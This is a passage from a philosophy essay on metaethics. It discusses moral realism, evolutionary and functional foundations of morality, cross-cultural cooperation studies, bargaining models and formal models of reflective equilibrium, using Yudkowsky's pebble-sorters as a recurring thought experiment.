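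In a 2025 book, the philosopher Timothy Williamson challenges a different part of Street's argument, the claim that rigidifying is not real realism. Justin Clarke-Doane (2026) examines this reply in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Suppose two communities use "good" for different properties and so talk past each other. Williamson asks why that should stop both of them from stating mind-independent truths. Only the choice of which property to talk about depends on them, as it does with any word, including "water".

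Clarke-Doane agrees, and concludes that realism of this sort is "cheap". The pebble-sorters know many independent truths about which heaps are correct, and we know many about which acts meet our own standard, so both species can be realists in this sense and be right. Such realism does not provide a reason to be guided by one set of truths rather than the other.

### Why act on these facts and not on others?

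Many realists think the role of moral facts is to guide decisions, and Enoch bases an argument for their existence on this idea. Physicists believe in electrons because they need them to explain what they observe. Enoch argues that, to deliberate, people similarly need irreducible truths about what they should do, and that this need justifies believing in such truths. Alex Worsnip describes this as a challenge to Enoch's opponents to say why being indispensable for explanation should justify belief if being indispensable for deliberation does not.

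Clarke-Doane doubts that such truths could settle a decision even if we knew them all. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. There is also a similar property, which he calls *ought-twin*, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide whether to do what they ought or what they ought-twin to do. It doesn't help to add that people ought to do what they ought, because they also ought-twin to do what they ought-twin. Learning which property the English word "ought" refers to wouldn't help either, since nobody would make this choice by consulting an expert on language.

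The puzzle is related to Eklund's work on alternative normative concepts, but Clarke-Doane aims it at anyone who thinks moral judgments state facts. He considers several replies.

One reply is that moral properties are more *natural* than their twins, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. Electrons seem to form a real category, whereas the set of things that are either electrons or teapots does not. He answers with an example from Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's tasty foods happen to share a chemical element. That wouldn't show that this community had better taste. The reply might also imply that we should sort pebbles, if we ought to follow the more natural standard, because being prime is a far simpler and more precise property than meeting the human standard.

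Another reply is that the twin properties don't exist, so moral facts have no rivals. But a person could still wonder whether to take any notice of moral facts. A more radical reply is that knowing what one ought to do *is* settling what to do, so no further question remains. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means here. If it is a factual relation, it has a twin too, and the question returns. If it is a commitment or an intention, the person ends the question by committing themselves, not by learning another fact, which is what expressivists say.

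Calling moral facts *objective* may not close the gap either. Shamik Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, distinguishes two ways a judgment can fail to be objective. First, its truth may depend on a point of view, as when the salt is to the right of the pepper for one diner and to the left for the diner opposite. Second, it may use a category that reflects something about us. Whether a footballer is offside depends only on where the players are, but people invented the offside rule, whereas the category of electrons seems to have been there already. "This heap is incorrect" and "this act fails our standard" are both objective in the first way, but in the second they may be more like "offside" than like "electron".

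Dasgupta argues that objectivity is partly a matter of *primitive normativity*, which no natural or supernatural fact could explain. He doesn't believe in primitive normativity, so he doesn't believe in objectivity either, but he says that anyone who keeps objectivity must accept primitive normativity too. If he is right, a realist who says "follow these facts because they are objective" has appealed to one more normative fact, and Clarke-Doane's question applies to that fact as well.

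The difficulty extends beyond ethics. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Physicists don't use such categories, but Dasgupta argued that if we value theories that use natural properties, other people could just as well "shmvalue" theories that use strange ones. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, replies that a proper understanding of objectivity answers the challenge. If there is a good reason to prefer "green" to "grue", moral realists may hope for a similar reason to prefer "ought" to a rival concept. They would still have to show that the reason supports morality and not the pebble-sorters' standard for heaps.

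In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, Tristram McPherson (2016) tries to explain the authority of "ought" by what people are doing when they ask what to do. They want to select an option in a way that isn't arbitrary, and he argues that this activity has norms of its own. This explains why tossing a coin does not answer the bystander's question about the switch. The pebble-sorter wants a non-arbitrary answer too, and to her, it would be arbitrary to abandon a heap one pebble short of 7 for something unrelated to primes. To settle the dispute, the norms of selection would have to rule out her way of choosing without relying on what humans already value.

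A realist can also reply that if "What shall I do?" doesn't ask for a fact, moral facts cannot be defective for failing to answer it. Clarke-Doane accepts much of this, and says that Williamson's realism may be true but may not matter. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child is in danger and that they can help. They don't also need to check that helping is good, and Williams thought that a person who stopped to check something of this kind would have "one thought too many". A kind bystander at the railway switch could decide what to do without knowing any moral facts as such, and a pebble-sorter could know all of them and still go back to sorting pebbles.

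## Evolution and natural function as a foundation

Darwin imagined a conscience very unlike ours in *The Descent of Man*, more than a century before Yudkowsky invented the pebble-sorters. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

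His theory of conscience explains why such a creature would feel guilty if she failed. Social instincts are always present, while hunger or anger passes and leaves only a faint memory. An animal that can look back on its actions will therefore regret giving in to a passing impulse. A bee who spared her brother in a moment of fondness would later feel that she ought to have killed him.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the hive's population. Darwin replied that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe thought Darwin's theory would destroy virtue if people came to believe it, and *The Times*, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, condemned it for undermining social order. Darwin answered that Cobbe had overlooked the fact that bees acquired their instincts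 for the good of the community. He suggested the general good as the standard of morality, and defined it as rearing as many healthy and vigorous individuals as possible. A hive that kills its drones might do well by that standard. If so, the history of the bees' values would count in favour of those values, and perhaps the same could be true of ours.

### From what evolved to what is good

The simplest proposal, usually associated with the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, is that conduct is good if evolution favours it. Darwin quotes Spencer's view that our ancestors' experience of what was useful built up over many generations into inherited moral intuitions. Biologists have since abandoned the idea that acquired habits are inherited, and it would only explain how people came to have moral intuitions. But Spencer also drew conclusions about what is good. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879)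 he held that the conduct people call good is the more highly evolved conduct, which does more to preserve the agent, the agent's children and other people.

Evolution has also produced tapeworms and lions that kill cubs. The biologist T. H. Huxley pointed out in 1893 that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and Moore complained in 1903 that Spencer treated "more evolved" as if it meant "better". Spencer could reply that he thought life was worth preserving only if it brought more pleasure than pain. But then his standard of value is pleasure, and evolution at most indicates which conduct tends to produce it. Someone who doubted that pleasure matters would have no reason to care how evolved an act was.

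The American biologist E. O. Wilson was more careful. In *On Human Nature* (1978) he accepted that some evolved tendencies, such as the readiness to attack strangers, have become dangerous, and he wanted people to understand their inherited tendencies better and choose among them. He still proposed the survival of the human gene pool as a cardinal value, arguing that each person is a temporary combination of genes drawn from the common pool and destined to return to it. Nothing about what to value follows from that fact alone. The philosopher Philip Kitcher tested the proposal by imagining that the gene pool will die out unless one of the last two people on earth forces the other to have sex. Hardly anyone thinks that the survival of the genes would make this right.

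Wilson also counted universal human rights among the basic values, so he could reject the use of force. Someone would then have to decide whether rights outweigh the gene pool, because biology provides no ranking of the two. People who already care about children can still use biology to learn what helps children thrive, or that few parents could follow a rule to treat their own children like strangers. Kitcher doesn't object to this use of biology, but a pebble-sorter biologist could give equally good advice about heaps.

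### Judging moral codes by what they are for

Kitcher himself looks for a foundation in the history of morality rather than the history of genes. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a technology that people have been developing for tens of thousands of years. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably enough to avoid constant quarrels, so they began to agree on rules. The original function of these rules was to remedy failures of altruism, cases where people did not respond to what others in the group wanted or needed. On this view, people make moral progress when they change their code so that it performs its function better.

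The philosopher David Copp has a related view that depends less on how morality began. Every society needs cooperation among its members and peace with its neighbours. Copp holds that a moral code is justified for a society if the society would best meet such needs by having its members generally accept that code.

These accounts improve on Spencer's because they can condemn things that evolved, such as a hostility to outsiders that keeps starting wars. They can also condemn a code that everyone in a society sincerely accepts. However, a function provides a standard for judging something without providing a reason to want it, even when the thing performs its function excellently, as a thumbscrew may. These accounts therefore still need to explain why anyone should care whether a moral code does its job.

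Kitcher and Copp can say that nearly everyone has a reason to care, because people who cannot rely on one another achieve very little, whatever they want. The pebble-sorters fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, so they should know this. Rules against murder and broken treaties would help them build correct heaps, just as they help us bring up children. So, unlike most of the other proposals, a functional account supports some of the same rules for both species, using premises that each already accepts.

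But the pebble-sorters would accept these rules only for the sake of heaps and where cooperation was useful to them. A child on a railway line has nothing to offer them. If her people were too weak to retaliate, a code that left her there might serve the pebble-sorters' society well. Kitcher could object that ignoring the child is the kind of failure morality exists to remedy. That may be true of human morality, but the pebble-sorters could say that their own rules were always meant to protect heaps.

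### Cooperation in sixty societies

Functional accounts would gain some support if moral codes everywhere turned out to be largely about cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used game theory to pick out seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They predicted that people in every culture would regard all seven as morally good.

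To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics in 60 societies from six regions of the world, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they recorded, 961 were that the behaviour was good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of his victims. They found respect for property described as good in 54 of the societies, helping relatives in 47, and dividing disputed goods in only 9. The last figure may be low partly because of what ethnographers happened to write down.

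A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 overall and only 0.14 for dividing disputed goods. The first two readers or the third found praise for such division in 207 paragraphs, but they agreed on only 22, mainly because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind. The readers settled these differences by discussion. They had never disagreed about whether a judgment was positive or negative, so the low agreement does little to weaken the main result.

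The coding instructions are more worrying because they counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. These phrases already imply approval, which may be the ethnographer's as much as the society's. *Gods are watching and so what* also lists general reasons for caution about coded databases of this kind, including missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

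Other critics doubt that cooperation covers all of morality. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom observed that people everywhere care about sexual conduct and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may be cooperation about sex, with infidelity treated as breaking a contract, and that Hindus may refuse to kill cows because they regard them as family. These suggestions could be right, but if any rule can be described as cooperative with enough ingenuity, we learn less from the finding that morality is about cooperation.

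Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies with software that detects vocabulary associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, in every region. But they validated the software against the earlier hand-coding, so any mistakes in the original categories could carry over.

Suppose that people everywhere do praise these seven things. The sampling was meant to reduce the risk that societies had copied one another, but all humans share ancestors and have to live together. This would lead them to praise loyalty whether or not it is good, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is, just as the pebble-sorters' agreement is weak evidence that correct heaps matter.

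The surveys are more useful against relativists who say that human moral codes have nothing in common. They give some support to Yudkowsky's assumption that humans share much of one standard, but people can share a list of values and still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value, and they had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse. Their list also counts taking revenge and favouring one's own group as forms of cooperation, and many people who feel inclined to do these things think they should resist.

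### Two ways to divide ten units

People can cooperate on fair or unfair terms. Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, studies this through a simple problem in which two people have to divide a cake and neither has any special claim to it. Suppose the cake has 10 units, and each person demands a number of units without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything.

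Rationality does not settle what to demand. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999) points out that two players could make any pair of demands even if both are rational and know that they both are. Jack may reasonably demand 9 if he thinks Jill will demand 1. Wagner remarks that models of bargaining almost always have infinitely many equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

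Evolution might do better than reasoning at selecting one of them. Suppose people meet at random, each person always makes the same demand, and demands that earn more than average become more common. If everyone demands 5, everyone earns 5. A newcomer who demands 6 gets nothing, and one who demands 4 gets 4, so neither demand can spread.

Now suppose that two thirds of the population demand 4 and one third demand 6:

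- Demanding 4 always succeeds, so it earns 4.
- Demanding 6 succeeds only against people who demand 4, so on average it earns 2/3 × 6 = 4.
- A newcomer who demanded 5 would also succeed only against people who demand 4, and would earn 2/3 × 5, or about 3.3.

A few people who start asking for half will therefore do worse than everyone else and disappear. If those who demand 6 became more common than one in three, they would clash with one another more often, earn less than 4, and become rarer again. This population is as stable as the equal one, although its members earn 4 on average and members of the equal population earn 5. Either norm can evolve, depending on how common each demand is at the start.

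Skyrms ran simulations from many random starting points. Torsell reports in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that equal division evolved from more of them than any unequal pattern did. In a version with ten slices of cake, equal division evolved about 62 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining runs ended with a mixture of players who demanded four slices and players who demanded six.

Equal division does better if people tend to meet others who make the same demand, because greedy players then meet one another more often. In one of his models, a small tendency of this kind was enough to eliminate the unequal outcome. Real encounters may not work this way, since a greedy person has good reason to seek out modest ones. Alexander's *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* defends the approach against critics with a model in which people's locations affect whom they deal with,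 but *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* argues that the results are very different if the model includes the genes behind people's dispositions.

Torsell models selection on preferences instead of fixed demands. Some of his agents care only about how many units they get. Others also dislike inequality, so receiving 2.5 units while their partner receives 7.5 is worth only 1.25 to them. The agents learn from repeated bargains with the same partner, and those who gain more units become more common. Agents who dislike inequality take over the population under a wide range of conditions, which suggests that a concern for fairness need not put an agent at a disadvantage.

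Other small changes favor unfair outcomes. Suppose people belong to two visible groups, and whenever members of different groups meet, the one from the first group demands 6 and the one from the second demands 4. Nobody can gain by changing only their own demand. The demands never clash and no units are wasted, so each pair earns a total of 10, as under equal division. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has studied how conventions like this arise. If we judged moral codes only by how well they prevent damaging conflict, this caste system would score as highly as equality. Kitcher and Copp would want to say that it neglects the needs of the lower group, and they may be right, but their objection depends on a view about how much each person's needs should count.

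*Bargaining with Neighbors* calls the equal split "fair division" but says that not much depends on the moral language. That is true of the mathematics, since the results would be the same if we called the caste system fair.

### Living well as a member of one's kind

Darwin noticed that people say a pointer ought to point and acts wrongly if it doesn't. The British philosopher Philippa Foot took this sort of judgment seriously in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on the work of the American philosopher Michael Thompson. Thompson studied sentences such as "the tadpole turns into a frog", which describes how frogs live rather than what usually happens to tadpoles, so it is true even though most of them die first.

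Descriptions like this provide a standard for judging individuals. Oaks need deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt together, so a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective too. Humans live by making agreements, bringing up children and helping one another, and they can't do this without some honesty and kindness. Foot concludes that a person who lacks these is defective as a human being, in the same sense that such a wolf is defective as a wolf. She is asking what part a trait plays in the life of a species, not how it helped ancestors to reproduce, so she does not appeal to evolution.

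Killing another male's cubs seems to belong to the lion's way of life as much as hunting does. Humans have often lived by raiding, and if raiding belongs to the human way of life, perhaps the gentle person is the defective one. Foot and Thompson can reply that a description of human life is not a tally of what most people have done, as the tadpole example shows. Thompson also thinks we know our own form of life partly by living it, not just by observing it from outside as we observe wolves. This answer seems fair, but it makes the theory depend on our values, because people who decide that promises belong to human life and raids do not are surely relying on what they already think of promises and raids.

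John McDowell raised a different difficulty in 1995. A wolf that acquired the power to reason could agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why *it* should join in, if it could get fed anyway. Foot answers that, for human beings, treating such needs as reasons is part of reasoning well, so someone who sees no point in keeping promises has a defect in their reasoning too.

Whatever its merits for humans, Foot's theory fits the pebble-sorters well. A natural history of the species would begin with "The pebble-sorter builds prime heaps." A pebble-sorter who kept abandoning her heaps to rescue human children would be defective, like a wolf that doesn't hunt, and if she saw no point in correct heaps, she would be reasoning badly for one of her kind. Foot could accept this, since she never claimed that what makes a good human also makes a good pebble-sorter. But natural goodness then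 gives each species its own standard, much as Yudkowsky's account of "right" does, and doesn't resolve their conflict over the railway switch.

### A history that explains without justifying

*The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, presents a dialogue about how a process as cruel as natural selection could produce creatures capable of love. Selection favoured mothers who loved their children, but it gave them love itself rather than a wish to spread their genes, so they can also love an adopted child. Friendship arose among people who exchanged favours over a long time, and true friends made a person more formidable than fair-weather friends did.

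Gandhi's concern for all humanity takes longer to explain. People argued in general terms about what should be done, they already had feelings about fairness and pain, and they liked simple principles. The result was "You should not hurt people", with no exceptions. The questioner complains that this sort of reasoning could explain anything anyone did. That is a reasonable criticism of the details, which Yudkowsky doesn't test, but his philosophical point depends only on some such history being true.

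The questioner still finds it amazing that something so ugly produced something so beautiful. Yudkowsky replies that we are judging by values evolution gave us, so we are marvelling that our values agree with themselves. The questioner then tries to defend altruism from first principles by saying it gives life a higher meaning than selfishness does. Yudkowsky answers that these are "just different principles", not first principles.

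Yudkowsky does not conclude that love is worth any less. Humans may admire flowers because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land, and knowing this doesn't spoil his pleasure in them. He also argues that love must have come from something that was not love, since otherwise it could never have begun. If so, a worthless origin doesn't discredit a value, and defenders of morality can say this to anyone who thinks evolution discredits morality. They should then be equally unimpressed by Spencer's attempt to use evolution to support it.

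The pebble-sorters' passion may never have been useful. Yudkowsky suggested that it arose through runaway sexual selection, a process described by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. If some early pebble-sorters happened to prefer mates who built prime heaps, their young would tend to inherit both the preference and the talent. As the preference spread, builders would leave more descendants, many of whom would also carry the preference, so it would spread further. The passion could grow for many generations without helping anyone to survive, until it left too little time for finding food.

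If whatever evolved is good, then correct heaps are good, and Spencer could hardly exclude them for lack of pleasure, since the pebble-sorters presumably enjoy building them. The passion for heaps is also good on the natural goodness account, because goodness there depends on the place heaps have in the species' life and not on how they got it. Kitcher and Copp could deny that heap-sorting is a moral value, since it did not arise to solve any problem of cooperation and has caused at least one war. But they would have to say the same of much that humans prize, including music and the beauty of flowers if those began in a similar way. A pebble-sorter would also ask why solving problems of cooperation matters, except as a means to correct heaps.

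She could write her own version of Yudkowsky's dialogue, asking how a mere courtship ritual that had nothing to do with whether 91 was prime produced minds noble enough to scatter Biko's heap. A friend could point out that she was admiring her own values, and that this was no reason to enjoy a heap of 7 any less.

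## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting principles and judgments to each other

People who find no foundation for their values in evolution or in the nature of agency can still try to improve those values. They can compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and, where the two conflict, change whichever they find less convincing. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state they reach when their principles and considered judgments fit together. Many moral philosophers now use this method. It begins with judgments people already hold, so a pebble-sorter can use it too.

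### From rules of inference to justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit the philosopher John Rawls with naming it and bringing it into ethics. Goodman observed that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify a rule by showing that it leads to inferences we accept. If a rule leads to an inference we cannot accept, we change the rule. If an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, we give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was a good one. In a rule-circular argument the rule only has to support itself, but here it has to fit many separate inferences, and it may not.

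Rawls used the same procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a just society:

1. Collect your *considered judgments*, the ones you make calmly, with relevant information and without an obvious source of distortion. Leave out any that you made in anger or because you stood to gain.
2. Look for principles that would lead to those judgments.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
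4. Repeat until nothing conflicts, and start again if a new case or argument causes trouble.

Suppose a woman believes that a just society is one that produces the most happiness, and also that slavery is unjust. She notices that her principle would allow slavery if it made the masters happy enough, so she gives up the principle. Another time, she may accept that people should help anyone in serious need when they can do so with little sacrifice, notice that she ignores famines abroad, and decide that her judgment was wrong. Considered judgments can be about general claims as well as particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have them "at all levels of generality", so "nobody deserves to be born rich" can be one too.

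The philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished two versions of the method in 1979. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles only to considered judgments. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles and the background theories that bear on them, such as theories of human psychology, of how societies work and of what morality is for. A man who thinks that criminals deserve to suffer may have a principle of punishment that fits all his judgments about particular crimes. He would then be in narrow equilibrium, but to reach wide equilibrium he would also have to consider his beliefs about free will. Daniels wanted the background theories to rest partly on judgments other than those the principles were designed to fit, because otherwise the theories would add no new support for the principles.

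The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. Similarly, people can revise any of their beliefs, but not all of them at once. The comparison leaves open whether people who start with different beliefs would end up with similar ones.

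### Seven judgments about heaps

A pebble-sorter living soon after Biko might judge that heaps of 2, 3, 5, 7, 13 and 91 are correct and that a heap of 9 is incorrect. She might then look for a principle behind these judgments.

| A heap is correct if and only if its number is | Judgments this contradicts |
|---|---|
| **odd** | 2 and 9 |
| **prime** | 91 |
| **prime, or 91** | none |

She can rule out "odd", because "prime" is about as simple and contradicts fewer of her judgments. The choice between the other two is harder. "Prime, or 91" fits everything she believes, but the exception looks ad hoc. "Prime" is simpler, but to accept it she must give up her judgment about Biko's heap.

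Her choice depends on how much she cares about simplicity and how much about keeping her initial judgments. Suppose she gives simplicity a weight of *w* and her judgments the remaining 1 − *w*. Suppose also that a principle with one condition scores 1 for simplicity and a principle with two scores 1/2. "Prime" keeps six of her seven judgments, so the totals are:

- "prime": *w* + (1 − *w*) × 6/7
- "prime, or 91": *w*/2 + (1 − *w*)

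The total for "prime" is larger whenever *w*, the weight on simplicity, is more than 2/9. If *w* is a half, "prime" scores 0.93 and "prime, or 91" scores 0.75, so she drops her judgment about 91. If *w* is a tenth, "prime" scores 0.87 and "prime, or 91" scores 0.95, so she keeps it. She may also be surer of some judgments than of others. If she reveres Biko and counts her judgment about 91 five times as heavily as each of the rest, she will drop it only if *w* is more than 10/21, or nearly a half.

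Her seven judgments don't determine what *w* should be. Wide equilibrium may help, because she probably has other beliefs that bear on the exception. If she thinks a heap's correctness cannot depend on who built it, and the only reason she can find for the exception is that Biko built a heap of 91, she has a reason to give up the exception. But a pebble-sorter who thought great leaders could make heaps correct would have a reason to keep it.

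### A model that a computer can run

Critics have often complained that "fit together" is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer with a model that a computer can run. The model has a fixed list of *N* sentences on a topic and their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's state is a pair (*C*, *T*), where *C* is the set of sentences the person accepts, called *commitments*, and *T* is a theory, a set of principles drawn from the same list. The theory must be consistent. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, as people's beliefs do, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation.

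Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a state is:

- **Account** (*A*) measures how well the commitments match what the theory implies. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person takes no view. Divide the total by *N*, square it, and subtract the result from 1.
- **Systematicity** (*S*) is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Subtract 1 from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences the theory implies (including the principles themselves), square the result, and subtract it from 1.
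- **Faithfulness** (*F*) measures how far the person has kept their initial commitments. Count 1 for each initial commitment that they have since dropped or denied, then proceed as for account. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

*Z* = *α*_A × *A* + *α*_S × *S* + *α*_F × *F*,

where the three weights add up to 1. The program keeps the commitments fixed and finds the theory that gives the highest *Z*. It then keeps that theory fixed and finds the commitments that give the highest *Z*, and it alternates in this way until neither changes. If several options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one at random. The score never falls and there are only finitely many states, so the process always stops. The person is in *full* equilibrium if no other state has a higher score and the theory implies all of their commitments and nothing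 else.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) illustrates this with runaway trolleys. A person starts with three commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent man to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may push a fat man in front of a trolley to save five. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third commitments but contradicts the second.

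With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the fourth sentence as their only principle and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. This state scores 0.99, compared with 0.91 for keeping all three original judgments as separate principles. But if systematicity has a weight of 0.1 and the other two have 0.45 each, keeping all three judgments scores 0.975 and giving up the original judgment about the bystander scores 0.972. The verdict on the bystander therefore depends on the weights, as the verdict on Biko's heap did. Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to set the weights, including leaving the choice to each person, which they admit could make the results seem quite arbitrary.

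The model measures simplicity by counting principles, which causes a problem in the heap example. If "a heap is correct if and only if its number is prime or 91" is a single sentence on the list, it counts as one principle and gets the maximum score on all three measures, so 91 still counts as correct whatever the weights are. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. That would work, but somebody has to decide which principles are complicated, and pebble-sorters who had always used one word for "prime or 91" might think "prime" was the complicated idea.

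### Do people reach equilibrium, and the same one?

Beisbart and colleagues ran their program from 500 random starting points on one small set of arguments. It reached a state with the highest possible score 95 per cent of the time, and three quarters of those states were full equilibria. When they varied the weights in another 500 runs, the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

Later tests were less encouraging. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tried 576,000 combinations of arguments, starting points, weights and versions of the model. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that 76 per cent of the original version's end states had the highest possible score, compared with 33 or 45 per cent for versions that change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people think. According to another chapter, *Full RE States*,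 only 9.3 per cent of the original version's end states were full equilibria. The earlier tests used a tidy example with two principles that each implied a good deal, and random arguments probably don't often supply such principles.

Even these tests involved at most nine sentences and their negations. The chapter *Summary* says that reconstructing one philosopher's paper on the trolley problem takes 25 sentences, so the program would have to consider about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision. Nobody has much idea how the method would perform on a whole morality.

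Freivogel used the original model to study whether different people would end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and gave each set two random starting points. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of these led to exactly one. The other 23 per cent could end in different equilibria from the same starting point, because the program broke ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent).

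People can also come closer without agreeing on everything. Freivogel found that the share of pairs who could combine their commitments without contradiction rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent in equilibrium. This rise exaggerates how far they moved towards each other, because part of it came from people removing their own contradictions. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, so they couldn't be consistently combined with any other set. When he measured how similar the commitments were, the typical gain was small, and people who started further apart tended to end further apart.

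Freivogel also examined the charge that people can justify anything by this method. For 30 sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria, so the method does eliminate a great deal. In all 30 sets, however, each sentence belonged to some equilibrium and so did its negation. Freivogel does not think this is a serious problem, because a single starting point almost never led to such conflicting results (8 out of 30,879). That reassures someone who worries that the method is arbitrary for one person, but it helps less with pebble-sorters and humans, whose starting points have very little in common.

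Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found much less agreement with a different model. Their simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle has a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. For example, a principle centred on YYYY with a limit of one feature in four covers YYYY, NYYY, YNYY, YYNY and YYYN. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, a simulated person can move the centre, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the case.

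In groups of ten people who had little in common, the average number of different equilibria was close to ten. Even people who started with the same principle and the same intuitions could reach different equilibria, because they resolved early conflicts differently and those choices affected later ones. Having more intuitions increased disagreement because it created more conflicts to resolve. Groups came close to full agreement only if their members shared a great deal, including the order in which they considered the cases.

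Some of this divergence comes from the models' design. These people never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, whereas Rawls expected people to revise their earlier judgments. The people in both models also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would bring their views much closer together. Still, both studies are evidence against the hope that careful reflection alone would lead everyone to the same values.

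### Coherent prejudices

Even if everyone did converge, a more basic objection would remain. Suppose a man in 1850 judges that women should not vote, own property or sit on juries. The principle that women need guardians is simple and fits all three judgments, so adopting it brings him closer to equilibrium, but he has only organised his prejudices. The American philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs fit together gives them no support unless some of them were credible to begin with, and that feeling sure of a moral judgment does not make it credible.

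Two other philosophers had already criticized Rawls along these lines. R. M. Hare complained in 1973 that Rawls relied on his readers sharing his opinions and treated their agreement as a test of truth. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that many of our considered judgments may be left over from religions we have abandoned, or from customs that suited conditions that no longer exist. In that case, he thought, we would do better to discard them than to look for principles that fit them.

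Defenders cannot answer just by giving initial judgments no weight. As the *Introduction* to Freivogel and Cacean's report notes, the model fails if faithfulness to those judgments has zero weight, because any single principle, combined with everything it implies, then gets the highest possible score. "Only heaps of 8 are correct" would score as well as "only prime heaps are correct", and "women need guardians" as well as "women and men have equal rights". Checking whether beliefs fit together can show that some must be given up, but something else has to determine which ones to keep.

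Daniels gave two replies. The first is that the objection applies mainly to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, the man in 1850 has to compare his principle with what he knows about women who run farms and businesses, and with his reasons for thinking he needs no guardian himself. Second, Daniels thought it too early to demand an explanation of why moral judgments are reliable. We trust reports of what people see partly because we have theories that explain why eyesight is reliable, but people had to trust many such reports before anyone could develop those theories.

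The first reply works against many real prejudices, because they often depend on factual mistakes or on exceptions people make for themselves. The second is weaker, because it lets people wait for an explanation without giving them much reason to expect one. Street would say that we already have an explanation of our moral judgments, and that it doesn't make them look reliable.

In 2003 Scanlon distinguished between using the method to *describe* a moral outlook, by finding the principles that best capture it, and using it to *decide* what to believe. Anyone could describe the outlook of the man in 1850 without justifying any of it. To decide what to believe, the man has to ask whether each of his judgments is true, and having always believed it does not settle the question. Scanlon argued that this method of deciding is the only defensible one, because every apparent alternative turns out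 to rely on it. Singer, for example, hoped to start from self-evident moral axioms, but he would still have to check that they seemed true on reflection and that he could accept what followed from them.

Scanlon's distinction answers the charge that the method merely tidies up opinions. But the man in 1850 may sincerely ask whether women need guardians, consider everything else he believes, and conclude that they do. If there is no better method, we can't blame him for using this one, but his conclusion may still be false.

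### Bad rules and monstrous starting points

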